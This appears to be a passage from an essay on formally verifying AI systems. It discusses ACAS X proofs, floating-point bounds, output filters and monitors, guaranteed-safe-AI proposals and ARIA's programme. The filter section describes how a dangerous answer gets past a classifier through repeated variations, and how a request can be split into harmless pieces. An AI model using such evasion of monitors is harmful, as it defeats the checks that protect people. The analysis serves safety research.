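Chip makers have proved multipliers correct since the 1990s, and the IEEE 754 standard gives the right answer for each multiplication. A model's calculations add up thousands of products, and there the standard doesn't settle the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A GPU may add in whichever order is fastest, so the specification has to allow a range of results. For a sum of n products it can be

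|computed − exact| ≤ n × u / (1 − n × u) × (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of a single operation. This bound holds for every order of addition, provided no number becomes too large or too small for the format. With 4,096 products and 32-bit arithmetic, the factor in front of the bracket is about 0.00024.

This target meets all the conditions of the historical argument because the routines are regular, the mathematics is old, and the specification outlasts any one chip. The obvious precedents are Intel's Pentium 4 proofs for the circuits and CompCert for the compiler.

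The bound limits numerical errors, but even a small error can change the text a model produces. If the model's scores for two possible next words are almost equal, a rounding difference can decide which one comes next, and everything after that word may differ too. A proof that treats the model's weights and sums as exact real numbers may therefore not hold for the program that actually runs.

Security work on AI chips is at an early stage. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) examines NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator (a chip design specialised for running neural networks). Its case study is deliberately limited to whether unauthorised requests can get through the block that receives configuration commands. Faults in individual chips need a separate defence, such as the coded arithmetic on the Roissy shuttle. Even a perfect chip does not prevent the model it runs from giving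 dangerous advice.

### ACAS X, a computed table that advises pilots

Few engineers have tried to prove anything about behaviour that an optimisation program chose. The nearest industrial precedent is ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's system for preventing collisions between aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, to descend, or to avoid climbing or descending. It selects the advice using a huge table of scores. An optimisation program calculated the scores from estimates of how aircraft move, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot.

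*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) analysed the table while ACAS X was still in development. The specification was unusually clear in requiring that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. No system can guarantee this from every starting position, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid each other.

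The team therefore worked out which positions are safe for each piece of advice. Suppose the pilot is climbing at a rate v, and ACAS X asks for a faster rate f. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards by at least a, normally a quarter of gravity, until the aircraft reaches f. If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft has risen after t seconds by at least

- v × t + a × t² / 2, while it is still accelerating;
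- f × t − (f − v)² / (2 × a), once it has reached f.

The advice is safe if the intruder is more than 100 feet below this lowest possible path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally. Positions above the path don't count as safe, because the pilot may climb faster than asked. The team used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that no near collision can occur as long as every piece of advice meets this condition. They also proved the condition equivalent to a formula that a computer can evaluate from the current positions and speeds alone, so checking one table entry covers infinitely many possible flights.

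They then checked all 648,591,384,375 points in the table. Assuming the pilot takes three seconds to react, about 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the condition but other advice would have met it. The remaining 97.7% were not all safe, because they include points at which no available advice met the condition.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, describe one case in detail. The pilot is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the two are approaching at 200 feet per second. They will meet horizontally in 20 seconds. The table's advice is "do not climb". Working out the heights, measured from where the pilot's aircraft started, shows the effect of obeying:

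| After 20 seconds | No advice | Pilot stops climbing |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot's aircraft | 660 ft | 68 ft |
| Intruder | 100 ft | 100 ft |
| Vertical distance | 560 ft | 32 ft |

Without the advice, the aircraft would have passed through the intruder's altitude while the two were still far apart. The ACAS X developers had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and were already correcting it. A similar case from the 2015 analysis led them to improve how the system estimates the time until two aircraft meet.

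Many counterexamples were less serious than they looked, because ACAS X can change its advice every second and often waits before disturbing a pilot. The team proved a second theorem, about advice that later advice can still correct. This reduced the counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. In one remaining counterexample, both aircraft are descending and the table's advice is to keep descending. Advice to climb at the start would have prevented a near collision, but by the time the pilot can respond to a correction, even the strongest one can't prevent it.

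The theorems assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and that ACAS X has the exact positions of both aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues call their check of the table a test rather than a verification, because real encounters fall between the table's points. ACAS X then blends the scores of the neighbouring points, and the advice with the best blended score can be advice that is not the best at any of them.

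*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes the assumption of straight flight by treating the encounter as a game. It proves that the pilot always has a safe manoeuvre, whatever the intruder does, if the encounter starts in a safe region and the intruder's acceleration stays within a limit. The proof needs this limit because a more agile intruder could always force a collision.

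*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that an earlier ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort. The paper automates the step that derives an explicit safe region from a flight path.

ACAS X shows that proofs can establish useful facts about a table nobody designed by hand, but it had advantages that a language model lacks. Seven quantities describe an encounter, and physics relates most of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments has 10^500 possible prompts of 100 items each, and no law of motion relates a prompt to its consequences.

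### "Never helps with a dangerous request"

A specification for this behaviour might begin like this:

for every request p and every answer r that the model can give: if p is dangerous, r does not help with it

Neither "dangerous" nor "help" has a definition that a prover could use. A parent and a poisoner may both ask which household chemicals never to mix. Someone can also divide a dangerous project into twenty individually harmless questions. A model that refuses everything would satisfy a specification that only forbids dangerous help, so the specification must also require useful answers, and that requirement is no easier to write.

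Researchers can prove narrower numerical properties of a network, using methods like Astrée's. Take a network with two units, each of which passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into 0:

output = unit(x) − unit(x − 1)

If x lies between 0 and 3, the output always lies between 0 and 1. An analyser that keeps a separate interval for each unit finds only that the output lies between −2 and 3. Tracking how the units are related would help, as it does for array positions, but a large model has many units in many layers, and the imprecision can grow from one layer to the next. Even an exact analysis would need a property stated in numbers.

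One way to get such a property is to put a filter after the model:

```
r := model(p)
if danger_score(p, r) < limit then
    return r
else
    return a refusal
```

It is easy to prove that a filter blocks every answer with a score at or above its limit, whatever the model's weights are. The hard part is making the score accurate, and in practice the score comes from another trained model. If that second model scores one dangerous answer in 1,000 below the limit, the proof still holds, but an attacker who tries 1,000 independent variations has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

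Jeannin and colleagues proposed a similar check for ACAS X, in which a monitor would replace advice from the table that falls outside the proved safe region. That filter would be much stronger, because its test for danger is based on a theorem about flight. The same approach could work for some of an AI agent's actions. "The agent never pays out more than £100 without a person's approval" is a precise property, and a small program that controls all payments could enforce it. Statement 5 of the historical argument is therefore too broad, because proofs can cover a model's behaviour when that behaviour has to pass through a narrow interface where the danger can be detected.

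### Proposals for guaranteed safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a framework for "guaranteed safe AI" that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. Their examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

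Sceptics reply that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require modelling its effects on a human body over years, but in 2022 simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was at the limit of research. They add that nobody sells a drone with a proof that it won't crash, although such a proof would be valuable.

Defenders answer that the synthesiser needs to settle only a narrower question, such as whether a sequence matches a known pathogen. Engineers could probably prove such a check correct, but it would not provide the broad guarantee, since a new pathogen would match nothing on the list. The drone argument has weakened, because the labour of writing proofs is no longer one of the reasons for the gap, but wind, worn motors and people on the ground are still hard to model.

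A buyer would also need to know that the proof describes the machine they actually have. *Safeguarded AI*, by Nora Ammann, lists this among the problems still to be solved. Ammann directs the programme of that name at ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. The programme set out in 2024 to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

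In May 2026 ARIA changed course, and Ammann gives two reasons. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled its own machine-learning work and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* announces a £20 million call for teams that work in eight-week sprints, with independent attackers testing each sprint's results. Keystone's money comes from this call, which according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page closed on 1 July 2026.

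The change fits the historical argument, because ARIA now starts with software that has clear specifications, but it is weak evidence for that argument. Neither reason for the change was that proofs about AI behaviour had failed, and the programme still plans to verify systems that contain neural networks, such as controllers for power grids. For these systems, the programme relies on certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. For example, if a controller at least halves the grid's deviation from its target at every step, the square of the deviation always shrinks, so the grid settles. A checker needs to examine only one general step. An AI system can search for a quantity that shrinks in this way even when the controller is a neural network. Engineers have equations for how a grid responds, so verifying its controller is much more like verifying ACAS X than verifying a chatbot.

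NIST (2026), the US standards agency, instead argues for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems to keep them secure. It cites as support a mathematical proof it announced, which extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI. A general limit of that kind would not rule out proofs about particular systems, just as the general limits on static analysis did not prevent Astrée from proving properties of particular programs.

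### Predictions that could fail

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would move formal verification from the fringe into mainstream software engineering. Surveys could test this. If agents write the proofs and formal verification is still much rarer in software than it is in chip design today, the labour of writing proofs was not the main obstacle.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* goes further and argues that verification is becoming essential to productivity, because people cannot use code produced at AI speed unless a machine checks it. The claim would be wrong if teams that only test their agents' code deliver as quickly and with as few serious faults as teams that verify it. A comparison of similar teams could settle the question, which one specialist's project cannot do.

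Ammann expects ARIA's programme to end in late 2027 and defines success as convincing demonstrations on important systems, together with the tools that made them possible. The programme's plans also depend on the most advanced models remaining reasonably steerable through 2030, which no proof assistant can check.

The argument from industrial history leads to predictions of its own, though it supplies no dates:

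- **Isolation before behaviour.** Someone will prove that a working inference server keeps its customers' data apart before anyone proves that a general-purpose model refuses all dangerous requests. A theorem about refusals would refute this if independent experts accepted its definition of danger and it did not depend on an unproved classifier.
- **Faults at the edges.** Most security faults in verified AI infrastructure will be in drivers, configurations, timing and missing properties. The prediction fails if investigators mostly find proved code that departs from its specification.
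- **Narrow interfaces.** Proofs about what AI agents may do will spread first where actions have a fixed form, such as payments and file access. Equally strong proofs about free-form advice would show that the historical argument underestimates what people can specify.
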